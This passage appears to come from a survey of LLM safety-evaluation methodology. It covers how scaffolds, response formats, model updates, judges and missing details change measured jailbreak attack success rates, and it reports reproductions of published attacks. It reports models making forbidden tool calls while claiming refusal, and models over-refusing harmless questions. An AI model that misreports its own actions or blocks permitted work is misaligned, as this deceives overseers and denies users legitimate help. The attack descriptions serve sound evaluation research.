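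Similarly, a small comparison suggests that two scaffolds with the same name can have very different effects. On 50 BBQ questions with DeepSeek, accuracy fell by 28 points under Gringras's map-reduce scaffold but by 4 points under a version built with LangChain, whose workers also see the original question.

The instructions inside a scaffold also affect results. Gringras compared chains that each made four calls to the model but gave it different instructions. With neutral instructions, BBQ accuracy stayed within 4 points of direct prompting for every model. With instructions to check aggressively for bias, BBQ accuracy fell for all six models, by 2.3 points for Opus and 22.0 for Mistral. The models more often said that the answer could not be determined when the passage contained it. Instructions to check aggressively for misconceptions raised TruthfulQA accuracy for all six.

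### The response format

Gringras then asked whether the response format matters without any splitting of the question. Five models answered 220 questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. The safe or correct rates were:

| Benchmark | Multiple-choice | Open-ended | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| BBQ | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
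| MMLU (general knowledge) | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

On the three safety benchmarks, switching between multiple-choice and open-ended questions changed scores by about 5 to 20 points, more than the pooled effect of ReAct or multi-agent scaffolds. The format can also change which model looks best. The least sycophantic model was GPT-5.2 in multiple-choice form (57.1% against 42.1% for Opus) and Opus in open-ended form (75.0% against 60.0% for GPT-5.2). A fixed rule scored the multiple-choice answers and a model judge scored the open-ended ones, so some of the difference between formats may come from scoring.

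Open-ended questions raised scores on BBQ and TruthfulQA, whereas map-reduce lowered them, so the format result does not directly explain the map-reduce result. The experiment that restored the answer options is better evidence that losing them contributed to the lower map-reduce scores.

For sycophancy, too, the pooled effect was a poor guide to individual models. Map-reduce changed the pooled rate of non-sycophantic answers by only 0.4 points, but the rate fell from 49.0% to 32.2% for Opus and rose from 11.0% to 29.8% for Llama 4, a 35.6-point difference between the two changes. Each rate rests on about 500 questions, so chance is not a plausible explanation. One possible cause is that some sub-questions repeated the user's opinions. This happened in half of Opus's cases and a quarter of Llama 4's, and both models agreed with the user more often when it did. Gringras found this pattern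 after the fact, and it does not establish a cause.

### Scaffolds under attack

Gringras's study shows that a scaffold can change a safety score by changing the test, and that refusals of plainly harmful questions can weaken. It does not measure resistance to an attacker, so the 7.3-point drop is not a rise in the attack success rate (ASR). Three of its benchmarks contain no requests that a model should refuse, and the fourth has only 125, sent without a jailbreak.

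Lee and colleagues did run an adaptive attack, PAIR, in their test of chemistry and biomedical scaffolds, in addition to sending their 50 harmful requests directly. The table gives PAIR's attack success rate (ASR).

| Scaffold | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6-Luna | GPT-6-Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | 2% | 10% | 2% |
| CACTUS | 36% | 60% | 66% | 24% |
| ChemToolAgent | 76% | 60% | 42% | 26% |
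| Biomni | 76% | 56% | 50% | 28% |
| STELLA | 62% | 54% | 50% | 30% |
| DrugAgent | 58% | 38% | 28% | 8% |

Against GPT-5.5, PAIR succeeded on 1 of 50 requests without a scaffold and on 30 of 50 inside either CACTUS or ChemToolAgent. Explicit refusals fell from 80% without a scaffold to 8% in CACTUS and 6% in ChemToolAgent.

Lee and colleagues ran only one PAIR search per request in each cell because of the cost. The Clopper–Pearson interval for 30 out of 50 is about 45% to 74%, far above the interval for one out of 50, so the choice of requests cannot explain the gap. But the interval does not account for chance variation in the search, and the 2% baseline looks low. When the requests were reworded in the past tense, the same GPT-5.5 without a scaffold gave at least one harmful answer in three tries for 26% of them. An attacker could therefore do much better than 2% against the bare model,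 and the scaffold's real effect may be smaller than 58 points.

CACTUS lowered the attack success rate against GPT-5.2 by 20 points. The drop is about two standard errors, and it was one of 20 comparisons, so it may be due to chance.

The tools do not seem to cause the increases. With GPT-5.5, the ASR was 54% in the full STELLA scaffold, 52% without its external tools and 56% without its memory. In Biomni, it was 56% with the tools and 60% without them. Other possible causes include the system instructions and the way the scaffold arranges its calls, but Lee and colleagues did not separate their effects.

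A higher attack success rate (ASR) may not mean that an attacker gets more useful help. DrugAgent raised GPT-5.2's best-of-three ASR on plain requests to 72%, but the model's accuracy on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 62% to 28%. Lee and colleagues did not have chemists check whether the harmful answers would work.

### Refusing in words and acting anyway

A model with tools can do harm without writing a harmful answer. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) gave six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, simulated tools in settings such as pharmaceutical research. They checked each tool call with fixed rules. All six models sometimes made a forbidden call and then refused in their final message. This happened 219 times even under a system prompt that stressed safety. An evaluator who read only the text would have counted those runs as refusals.

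The share of runs without a forbidden tool call varied by 21 to 57 percentage points, depending on the model, between a neutral system prompt, one that stressed safety and one that encouraged tool use. The last told the models to "always call the relevant tools first", so some of the variation comes from models following that instruction.

*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) compared chat with tool use on 384 matched harmful requests. Each of five open-weight models made unsafe tool calls on some of the requests it refused in chat, from 10% of them for Command R 7B to 52% for Qwen3-14B. Qwen made unsafe calls on 54% of all the harmful requests, so its refusals in chat were almost no help in predicting whether it would make an unsafe call. Command R's low rate is less reassuring than it looks, because it used a tool on only 11% of the harmful requests and every use was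 unsafe.

The prompts in the tool condition name specific tools, so the two conditions differ in wording as well as scaffold.

### Scaffolds built for safety

Developers also build scaffolds to make models safer, but these do not always work on other models. Khan and colleagues tuned a safety wrapper on Claude Haiku 4.5, then tried it on GPT-5.3-Codex, where success on harmful requests rose from 1.3% to 10.7%. They think that instructions written to stop Haiku refusing harmless tasks acted as permissions. The evidence is thin because the test was a single run on 150 items. Across all attack types in the test, the wrapper fixed four failures and caused ten, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.18).

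A later version, also tested with one run per condition, significantly lowered the unsafe rate on two of six models, the two that had been least safe without it (12.9% to 7.1% and 10.2% to 3.6%). *EvoSafeHarness* (2026) instead builds a separate safety scaffold for each pairing of model and task domain. Across 15 pairings, the ASR of direct attacks fell from 50.9% to 12.6%.

### Small averages and large exceptions

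Gringras finds that two of three scaffolds barely change the pooled score and the choice of scaffold alone explains only 0.5% of the variation in outcomes. Lee and colleagues find changes of up to 70 points, but these results conflict less than they seem to.

An average can hide large changes, because gains and losses offset each other and a few large changes can be mixed with many small ones. Lee and colleagues' results on plain requests include a few such large changes. Ten of the 20 combinations of model and scaffold showed no increase in the ASR, and the median change was +1 point. The mean was +9.5 points, mostly because of DrugAgent with GPT-5.2 (+70) and GPT-5.5 (+46). In Gringras's score, a drop in over-refusal can also offset a rise in harmful answers, which can't happen in an ASR.

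Under PAIR, the ASR rose in 19 of 20 combinations, by a median of 27 points, so cancellation does not explain these results. The two studies probably got different results here because they tested different things. Gringras used general-purpose scaffolds and no attacker, and ReAct's three simple tools went unused in about three-quarters of its runs. Lee and colleagues used specialised research agents and an adaptive attacker. Nobody has run Gringras's scaffolds under PAIR, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from the attack and how much from the scaffolds.

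Neither average reliably predicts the result for a particular product. Putting Opus 4.6 inside a map-reduce scaffold lowers its refusal score by about 19 points, even though the same scaffold raises the average for the six models.

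## Results across model versions

Outsiders usually don't know what changed when a provider replaces one model version with another, whereas researchers who change a template or a scaffold do. Outsiders can send the same prompts to both versions and compare jailbreak and refusal rates, but the comparison is only observational, because the provider may have changed several things at once and announced few of them.

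### Comparisons from 2023

In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether old jailbreaks kept working after OpenAI updated GPT-3.5 several times in 2023. They gathered 1,405 jailbreak prompts shared on Reddit, Discord and other sites. On the version released on 6 November 2023, about 71% of the prompts they tested had an attack success rate (ASR) below 10%. They took this as a sign that OpenAI had added a safeguard without announcing it.

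Comparing model versions on jailbreak prompts that people have shared favours the newer version. People share a jailbreak because it works on the version they are using, so these prompts target the weaknesses of older versions. Almost any change to the model would tend to lower the ASR on these prompts, even a change that opened new weaknesses. Finding the new weaknesses would take prompts written for the new version.

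Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, sent the same 100 sensitive questions to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They sent each question once as written and once inside a popular jailbreak, and labelled by hand whether the model answered directly.

| Share of questions answered directly | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, question as written | 21% | 5% |
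| GPT-4, with the jailbreak | 78% | 31% |
| GPT-3.5, question as written | 2% | 8% |
| GPT-3.5, with the jailbreak | 100% | 96% |

Both drops for GPT-4 are too large to be sampling error on 100 questions, while the changes for GPT-3.5 are small enough to be chance. Over the same three months, the jailbreak became much weaker on GPT-4 but stayed almost fully effective on GPT-3.5.

GPT-4 also became less willing to answer harmless questions. In March it answered 97.6% of the 1,506 questions in a public opinion survey, and in June it answered 22.1%. Its average reply to the sensitive questions shrank from more than 600 characters to about 140, partly because it stopped explaining its refusals. A keyword judge tuned to the long refusals of March might have misclassified the short ones of June. Chen and colleagues avoided this risk by labelling the responses themselves.

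### Families and generations

Refusal behaviour may change less between generations of one model family than between families. Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, measured over-refusal and harmful answers in 21 open-weight models. They compared generations of Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen on ToxiGen, a collection of statements about social groups, some hateful. Llama's over-refusal rate rose only from 6.6% in Llama 2 7B to 8.6% in Llama 3.1 8B, and its rate of harmful answers to toxic prompts stayed below 0.12%. Qwen's over-refusal rate was low in every generation.

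They checked the pattern with an analysis of variance, which divides the variation between families by the variation within them. The ratio was 5.73 for over-refusal (p = 0.07) and 3.42 for harmful answers (p = 0.14), so neither result is statistically significant. The test seems to have covered only two families with three generations each, so the ratio would have had to exceed about 7.7 to reach significance. The stable rate of harmful answers is also weak evidence, because a rate near zero has little room to vary.

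The result also depends on the test. In the text-labelling study by Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, false refusals on one task almost disappeared between Llama 2 and Llama 3.2. Hasan and Biswas acknowledge that the pattern may not hold for future generations, because it depends on developers keeping the same training goals.

Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, tested four families of commercial models that accept images and text. Professional testers wrote 726 harmful prompts, half with an image and half in text only. The researchers sent the same prompts to four models and later to a successor of each. People rated how harmful each response was. The table shows the ASRs from the paper's appendix.

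| Older and newer model | All prompts | With an image | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and GPT-5 | 19% → 27% | 9% → 27% | 30% → 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 4.5 | 9% → 19% | 5% → 19% | 12% → 20% |
| Qwen VL Plus and Qwen Omni | 39% → 34% | 47% → 35% | 31% → 33% |
| Pixtral 12B and Pixtral Large | 62% → 55% | 61% → 50% | 63% → 60% |

Claude had the lowest attack success rate in both phases, followed by GPT, Qwen and Pixtral. Between phases, the rate rose for Claude and GPT and fell for Qwen and Pixtral. GPT's overall rise came entirely from prompts with images, so a text-only test would have shown a slight improvement. The newer GPT and Claude models also gave fewer outright refusals than the older ones.

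The increases for GPT and Claude are larger than sampling error on 726 prompts can explain, but differences between raters may explain part of them. Seventeen people rated the first phase and twelve rated the second. In the paper's statistical model, comparisons with GPT-4o have standard errors of about 0.06 for models in the same phase and 0.24 for models in the later phase, as one would expect if mostly different people rated the two phases. A stricter second group would have raised the ASRs of all four newer models, but that alone could not explain why ASRs rose for two families and fell for the other two.

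Some of the pairs also differ in more than age. For example, Pixtral Large is larger than Pixtral 12B. Another reason for doubt is that the paper's main text gives GPT-4o's first-phase ASRs as 7% with images and 4% without, while the changes that Ford and colleagues report match the appendix.

### When the newer model is easier to break

A newer release can be less robust than the one before it. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) compared three Anthropic models on 7,826 harmful requests, using the same two automated attacks on each. Tree search tries many versions of a prompt and keeps the promising ones, while the persuasion attack rewrites the request once, without feedback. A response counted as a successful jailbreak only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, labeled it harmful.

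| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASR, both attacks | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| ASR, tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| ASR, persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Attempts that drew any response | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |
| ASR among answered attempts, tree search | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |
| ASR among answered attempts, persuasion | 3.07% | 0.69% | 9.50% |

Fable 5.1, the newest of the three, had three times the ASR of Fable 5. With more than 15,000 attempts per model, sampling error is negligible. Fable 5 had the lowest ASR whether one judge's vote or all five were needed. Fable 5.1 had the highest ASR when at least three judges had to agree, and Opus 4.8 had the highest when one or two votes were enough.

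Franco tested Fable 5.1 some months after Fable 5 and with a different attacker model, which seriously weakens the comparison between them. A version of Qwen3-32B wrote the attack prompts in the first round, and a version of the newer Qwen3.8-27B wrote them in the second. If the newer attacker writes better prompts, Fable 5.1 would look worse than it is. For tree search, the model that scored responses during the search also changed.

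Franco gives three reasons why the difference in attackers probably doesn't explain all of the results. A stronger attacker should help both attacks about equally, but the persuasion gap was far larger than the tree-search gap. A stronger attacker also shouldn't make the target safer in any category, yet the tree-search ASR on child-safety requests fell from 10.2% to 5.5%. Finally, the two attackers are similar in size and both derive from Qwen models.

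None of these arguments is conclusive. The persuasion attack gets only one try, so it may depend more on the attacker's writing skill than a search does, since a search can correct its mistakes. A new attacker may be better at some topics and worse at others, and two related models of similar size can differ in skill. Franco considers the direction of the change reliable but its size uncertain, and says that running the new attacker against Fable 5 would settle the matter, which nobody has done yet.

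Part of Fable 5's lead comes from how often it gave no response. Among answered attempts, tree search succeeded about as often on Fable 5 as on Opus 4.8, though the models answered different sets of prompts, so the comparison is inexact. The persuasion gap remains large whether or not unanswered attempts are counted. If a filter outside the model blocked the unanswered attempts, the 2.72% measures Anthropic's whole service, including the filter an attacker would face, and the rates among answered attempts are closer to the model's own behaviour.

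The average also doesn't show that ASR fell in some categories and rose in others. On cybersecurity requests, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 had ASRs of 0.3% and 1.2%, compared with 9.2% for Opus 4.8. However, Fable 5.1 had an ASR of 45.6% on requests about psychological manipulation, and Fable 5 had the highest ASR of the three models on misinformation, at 21.7%.

The study does not cover Anthropic's models after Fable 5.1. It also does not show a general trend, since newer models from other companies have sometimes done much better than their predecessors. For example, GPT-6 Astra refused far more of OpenAI's cyber jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol did.

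### Aliases and silent updates

Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 have different names, but often the model changes while the name stays the same. DeepSeek's alias "deepseek-chat" pointed to ten successive releases over 19 months, according to *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026). DeepSeek listed them in its public release notes, so a careful researcher could work out which model had answered. Abraham and Bucknall define a silent update as a change that materially affects users and that the provider does not disclose. It can happen under an alias, or under a fixed snapshot when the provider introduces a new system prompt or safety filter.

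Older papers often give only an alias for the model they tested. *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) identifies two of its target models as "gpt-3.5-turbo" and "gpt-4". OpenAI pointed each of those names at more than one snapshot, so readers cannot tell from the names which versions produced the attack success rates.

In August 2026, Abraham and Bucknall published an audit of nine companies that offer their own models through an API.

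| What the companies provide | Companies |
|---|---|
| Dated or versioned model names | 9 of 9 |
| Quantitative safety results | 7 of 9 |
| Documentation of snapshots that a user can select | 5 of 9 |
| A central list showing which snapshot each alias points to | 2 of 9 |
| A safety report that names the exact snapshot tested | 1 of 9 |
| A way for outsiders to check that the model served is the one in the safety report | 0 of 9 |

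Anthropic is the only company in the fifth row, and it gets only partial credit. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.7 says that the tests used the final released snapshot, but some of the results are the highest scores across several internal versions. OpenAI's GPT-5 system card uses the labels "gpt-5-main" and "gpt-5-thinking" without saying which dated snapshots they refer to. If an outside evaluator gets a different refusal rate from the one in the card, public information is not enough to tell whether the test method or the model version caused the difference.

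The standard in the last row is demanding, because a company could serve exactly the model it tested and still fail if outsiders had no way to verify that. But the standard is possible to meet. Replicate, which hosts other developers' models, identifies each deployment by a code computed from its contents, so an evaluator can check later that the files are the same.

One author scored the companies, and the other then checked whether the evidence supported the scores. Even so, the paper lists "claude-sonnet-4-6" as an alias in one place, although Anthropic says it is a fixed snapshot.

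A retest of ChatGPT-5 shows how much a model's behaviour can change behind an alias. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk et al., 2026) used 14 scenarios from SpiralBench, a test in which one model plays a user who is open to delusional or conspiratorial ideas. After each of 20 turns, a judge model looks for harmful behaviour, such as reinforcing a delusion, and helpful behaviour, such as suggesting outside help. SpiralBench's creator had tested "gpt-5-chat-latest" in mid-August 2025 and found about ten times as much harmful as helpful behaviour. When Kirgis and colleagues tested the same alias in early October, they found roughly the reverse.

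Results for an older model, GPT-4o, barely changed between the two dates, so a difference in the test setup is less likely to have caused the reversal. The size of the reversal is less certain than its direction. Human graders found about 2.6 times as much helpful as harmful behaviour in the October conversations, a ratio well below the judge model's. Each date also has only one run of 14 conversations. The test measures how a model treats vulnerable users, so the result does not apply directly to jailbreaks.

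Kirgis and colleagues tested an alias, which OpenAI may have pointed at a new snapshot. They therefore go too far in concluding that safety testing is "practically for naught" if a model can change the next day while its version stays the same. Testing a dated snapshot would remove this source of change, though it would not rule out silent changes to the software around the model.

In autumn 2025 a change of this kind seems to have affected Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* asked it to rate the credibility of the ethnonationalist claim from 0 to 100. Between 27 October and 3 November, Grok 4's answers through the website ranged from 10 to 92 and averaged 33. Between 8 and 11 November, they averaged 71 and hardly varied. The average through the API was 24.8 in both periods. xAI published no explanation, but on 7 November Musk reposted a message that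 cited internal sources about new system prompts.

Refusals can also disappear in a later version. Claude Opus 4.1 refused to rate the claim in every run on Claude's website, but *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* found that Claude Opus 4.6, tested the same way in February 2026, gave it a score of 15.

### How much change counts as drift

Two runs of the same snapshot rarely agree completely, so two versions would show some disagreement even if the provider had changed nothing. To measure this noise, researchers use a null test, in which they run one version twice under identical conditions. They count a difference between versions as drift only if it is larger than the difference between those two runs.

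Chen and colleagues ran each version of GPT-3.5 twice on their opinion survey to see how much its answers varied by chance. The March and June 2023 versions gave different answers to 27% of the questions. Two runs of the March version differed on 2.8% of the questions, and two runs of the June version differed on 7.0%, so randomness accounts for only a small part of the 27%.

A short calculation shows how to remove it. Suppose the old version refuses a particular request with probability *p* and the new version with probability *q*. If each answers once, the chance that one refuses and the other does not is

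*p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*) = [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)] + (*p* − *q*)².

The part in square brackets is the average of the two versions' rates of disagreement with themselves, 2*p*(1 − *p*) and 2*q*(1 − *q*). The last term is zero if the versions are equally likely to refuse. Subtracting the average self-disagreement from the disagreement between versions therefore leaves only the real change. The same subtraction works for questions with more than two possible answers. For the opinion survey, it gives 27% − 4.9%, or about 22%.

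Moderate shifts barely change this measure because it squares the difference. If every request went from a 50% chance of refusal to 60%, the refusal rate would rise by 10 percentage points, but disagreement would exceed its background level by only 1 point. Comparing refusal rates directly is a better way to detect a change in the overall rate, because random differences in the two directions tend to cancel out.

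*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) applied the null test to rates of this kind. Kaplan used two small open-weight models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and deliberately created drift by training versions of them on mixtures of correct and harmful advice. One set of questions tested whether the models sought more resources or power than their task required, and another consisted of 35 harmful requests. Each of 40 configurations answered every question twice. With 95% confidence intervals, about 2 of the 40 should show a difference between the two runs by chance alone. Two did on the questions about resources and power, and none did on the harmful requests.

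Kaplan also calculated the smallest drift that the test would detect 80% of the time, which is 2.8 standard errors. A measured difference has to reach 1.96 standard errors to be significant at the 5% level. For 80% of repeated tests to reach that threshold, the true difference has to be 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in total.

For the 35 harmful requests, the smallest detectable change was 11 to 23 percentage points, depending on the versions compared. Qwen refused 87.1% of them before any extra training and 78.6% after training on correct medical advice, an 8.5-point drop that was too small to distinguish from noise. Detecting a 5-point drop would take roughly 170 to 760 similar requests. A test of 50 requests can reveal a large drop in safety between versions but will usually miss a modest one.

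The variation between back-to-back runs can understate the noise in a comparison made months apart. When Kaplan ran the same unmodified model on different server instances, its results varied by up to about 3 points.

Settings can also hide a real change. One version of Qwen, trained on advice that was 75% harmful, looked almost the same as the version trained on correct advice when both reasoned before answering. With reasoning switched off, its share of acceptable answers on the first set of questions was 30 points lower. Kaplan therefore recommends testing versions with reasoning on and off. The finding comes from a small model that Kaplan changed deliberately, so a provider's ordinary update may behave differently.

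Few comparisons between versions include a null test. Chen and colleagues ran one for the survey but reported none for the jailbreak. Ford and colleagues collected one response per prompt from each model. They had more than one person rate many of the responses, which measures disagreement between raters but not variation in a model's responses to the same prompt.

### What caused the change

A difference that passes the null test can still have several causes. Developers may have trained new weights, added a filter, rewritten the system prompt or blocked prompts that had become public. Any of these can look like the same drop in ASR from the outside. Ford and colleagues state that API access does not let them attribute their results to any particular cause.

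Comparing a model's API with its website sometimes helps explain why scores changed. In the Grok case, the website's scores changed while the API's stayed the same, which suggests that something around the model changed, such as the system prompt. But the two interfaces may have been running different snapshots under the same name.

When two tests use different interfaces on different dates, either change could explain a difference in results. *Speak Out of Turn* (2024) reports that some jailbreaks worked on Google's Gemini Pro through the API on 14 February 2024 but failed on the online version a week later. The researchers thought Google's staff had noticed the problem and fixed it, but the website may instead have had a stricter filter all along.

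It is hard to confirm that developers block published prompts, for a similar reason. *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering* (2023) found that successive versions of one famous jailbreak worked better and better, and attributed the older versions' failures to OpenAI banning them. But the study compared versions of the prompt, so the later ones may simply have been better written.

Rewording a published prompt is a more direct test, because a lightly edited copy should still work if the provider has only blocked the exact text, but not if the model has become more resistant in general. Shen and colleagues tried this on the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5. The most effective jailbreaks had an ASR of 47.7%, which rose to 77.8% when they changed 5% of the words and to 85.7% when they changed 10%. OpenAI's safeguard therefore seems to have depended heavily on exact wording. Shen and colleagues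 also found five prompts with an ASR of 95% on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, one of which had been online for more than 240 days, so publication did not guarantee a fix.

The best way to narrow down why results differ between model versions is to run the old and new versions side by side, with the same attacker, judge and settings. OpenAI did this when it reran earlier models for its GPT-6 Astra system card. Outsiders have less time to rerun old versions because providers retire them. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, while Amazon's cloud service listed the model until 10 September. An evaluator could have used Amazon's copy in the meantime, but the filters around it may have differed from Anthropic's.

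## Reproductions of published attacks

Researchers can check a published attack success rate (ASR) by rerunning the attack. By then the provider may have changed or retired the model, and the paper may leave out settings needed for the rerun. A different rate therefore does not prove that the first team made a mistake.

### Rebuilding 30 attacks

Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak Foundry*, used AI agents to rebuild 30 published attacks. One agent read the attack's paper and wrote a plan, a second wrote the code, and a third checked the code against the plan. The agents could also consult the original researchers' code for 22 attacks, but had only the paper for the other eight. The team then ran each attack on one of the models from its original paper, with the same set of requests and, where possible, the same judge.

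On average, the rebuilt attacks had ASRs 0.26 percentage points higher than the published ones. Individual gaps ran from −16 to +20 points, with a standard deviation of about 8. Chance probably explains a good part of that spread. If an attack has a true ASR of 85% and two teams each test it on their own random sample of 50 requests, the difference between their results has a standard error of √(2 × 0.85 × 0.15 / 50), or about 7 points. Many of the tests seem to have used 50 requests, since 17 of the 30 reproduced rates are multiples of 2%. The standard error would be smaller if both teams used the same 50 requests, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole spread.

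The average gap is close to zero partly because Fang and colleagues' system tried to repair attacks that scored low. When a rebuilt attack scored more than 10 points below its published rate, another agent looked for errors and repaired the code, and the system kept the repaired version if it scored at least as well as the earlier one. Attacks that scored far above their published rates got no such check. Five of the six attacks that went through this process improved, and the mean gap for the six shrank from −16.2 to −7.6 points. By these figures, the mean gap for all 30 attacks would have been about −1.5 points without the repairs.

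Reproductions also tended to have higher ASRs when the team had the original code. The eight attacks rebuilt from text alone averaged 4.5 points below their published rates, and the other 22 averaged 2 points above. Those two groups contain different attacks, so Fang and colleagues also rebuilt five attacks both ways. The mean ASR was 66.5% from the paper alone and 86.3% with the code, compared with 77.0% in the original papers. The code added only about 5 points for two of the five, but it added 49 for GTA, an elaborate attack, raising its ASR from about 51% to the published 100%. The five are not typical, because the team chose some of them for their gains over the published rates, which were the largest.

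The result also depends on which model reads the paper and writes the plan. When Kimi-K2.5 wrote the plan instead, GTA's ASR fell from 100% to 46% and that of another attack, ReNeLLM, fell from 72% to 54%, while a simpler attack's ASR barely changed. A failed reproduction is therefore weak evidence against a published rate, especially when the attack is complicated.

### Details that papers leave out

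According to Fang and colleagues, the original code mostly supplied small details, such as default settings, exact message formats, and when to retry after a failed attempt, rather than missing ideas. The attack that most exceeded its published result was SATA-MLM, which reached 88% instead of 68%, and they attribute much of that difference to stronger retries. Refinement helped most with attacks that had many unstated defaults.

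It did not help the ISA attack, which reached 56%, compared with the published 72%. The reproduction's core code already matched the original, so Fang and colleagues suspect that the message formatting and the limit on response length caused the gap. They proposed this explanation after the fact and did not test it by changing these details one at a time.

In the 2026 version of their position paper, Beyer and colleagues ran GCG against Llama 3.1 8B in six setups that a careful researcher might choose. The attack success rate was 77% with the message format that Meta recommends, 85% with the format built into a popular software library, 71% when they compressed the model's weights to save memory, and 47% when they left out the system message. The gaps of a few points may be due to chance, but readers of a paper that omitted any of these choices could not tell which rate to expect.

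Missing details are common in other research on language models too. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* (2025) examined 85 articles. Only 29 gave the temperature setting, and eight did not name the model. Among 69 studies that used commercial models, only five were fit for reproduction. Two of the five could be partly reproduced, and none could be fully reproduced.

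### Reruns with a stricter judge

Fang and colleagues kept each paper's own definition of success, so the original judge's mistakes can carry over into the reproduced rates. Other teams have rerun attacks with a different judge.

In 2023, *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* reported that translating requests into less common languages drew actionable answers from GPT-4 79% of the time. The rate for Scots Gaelic alone was 43%. *A STRONGREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) reran the Scots Gaelic attack and found the answers "generally vacuous or incoherent". The original paper had printed only the opening of its example response. *How to evaluate jailbreak methods* (Bowen, Emmons and colleagues, 2024), a later article by the same team, explained that the response in the rerun began just as alarmingly but continued with advice too vague to use. The translation results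 from Nguyen and colleagues show the same weakness on three other models.

Bowen and colleagues tested 37 attacks. Many of those reported to succeed almost every time scored below 0.2 out of 1 on GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.1 70B, all now old models. The score measures how specific and convincing the answers are, so 0.2 does not mean an attack success rate of 20%. One reason for the low scores is that an attack can make a model less capable. GPT-4o answered 75% of a set of general knowledge questions correctly without an attack, but fewer than 15% under some of the attacks.

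*JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reran 11 attacks on four Llama and eight GPT models, using 60 requests and one judge throughout. The judge counts an attack as successful only if the model understands the request and answers it completely. Newer models tended to have lower ASRs than older ones, most clearly within the same family. Some smaller models had lower ASRs than larger ones because they could not follow complicated instructions and gave incoherent or irrelevant answers. These models only look safer, and a more capable successor with the same safety training could be easier to jailbreak.

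Some attacks also did much worse than in their original papers. Huang and colleagues attribute this to attacks that restate or split up the request until its meaning changes, so the model complies but answers a different question.

To save money and treat the attacks alike, the study generated the prompts with only two models, Llama 2 7B and GPT-4o mini, and sent the same prompts to all 12 target models. Attacks that adapt to their target usually do worse on other models, which could partly explain why the attacks succeeded less often on newer models and less often than in the original papers.

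The reported accuracy of judges can also be hard to reproduce. On 330 labelled responses, Huang and colleagues found that the StrongREJECT judge agreed with people 80.9% of the time and their own judge, *JailMeter*, 97.3% of the time. When Mu tested both on the same responses with a different scoring model, StrongREJECT's agreement rose to 93.0% and JailMeter was not among the best three judges. JailMeter's accuracy also fell to 91.2% in Huang and colleagues' own tests when they replaced GPT-4o mini with the larger GPT-4o.

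### Different rates for the same attack

The table compares rates that different teams published for the same attack and model. Fang and colleagues took the earlier rates in the first four rows from the original papers. "History" marks figures from before 2025.

| Attack and model | Earlier rate | Later rate | Possible cause of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR on GPT-4 | 62% (2023, history) | 64% (Fang and colleagues) | Chance |
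| DeepInception on GPT-4 | 41.6% (2023, history) | 42.0% (Fang and colleagues) | Chance |
| SATA-MLM on GPT-4o | 68% (2024, history) | 88% (Fang and colleagues) | Stronger retries |
| ISA on GPT-4.1 | 72% (2025) | 56% (Fang and colleagues) | Message formatting, response length |
| GCG on Llama 2 | 31% (2023, history) | 4%, 18% or 34%, depending on the judge (Nguyen and colleagues) | Judge, requests, settings |

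The 31% for GCG comes from Yangsibo Huang and colleagues, who used GCG as the baseline for their Generation Exploitation attack. It is close to the 34% in the next column, but probably by coincidence, because the 34% comes from keyword matching. The study in that column got only 4% with the classifier that Yangsibo Huang's team trained. If the 31% came from the same classifier, the two studies differ in something other than the judge, such as the requests, the sampling settings or the size of the model.

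The judge is the easiest cause to isolate, because researchers can score the same responses twice. Nguyen and colleagues measured PAIR's ASR on Llama 2 as 88%, 60% or 8%, depending on the judge. Beyer and colleagues had two popular judges score more than five million responses, and the gap between the judges' ASRs reached 25 points for some attacks. This gap also varied by up to 24 points across four models derived from Mistral 7B, so changing the judge can change which model looks safer.

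Message formatting is the next best-established cause, based on the GCG experiment. Other causes are hard to separate after publication because a paper may not identify the model snapshot or list the requests it tested.

### How much has changed since the position paper

Beyer and colleagues (2025) objected that the usual collections of 100 to 500 harmful prompts are too small for reliable comparisons, and that researchers often test only a subset without explaining how they chose it. A fair comparison then requires rerunning every earlier method on the new subset. They also objected to comparing attacks that test one final prompt with attacks that judge many responses. In *SoK*, Hong, Feng and colleagues (2025) similarly found that most teams develop and evaluate their methods in isolation, with incompatible datasets, cost assumptions and metrics.

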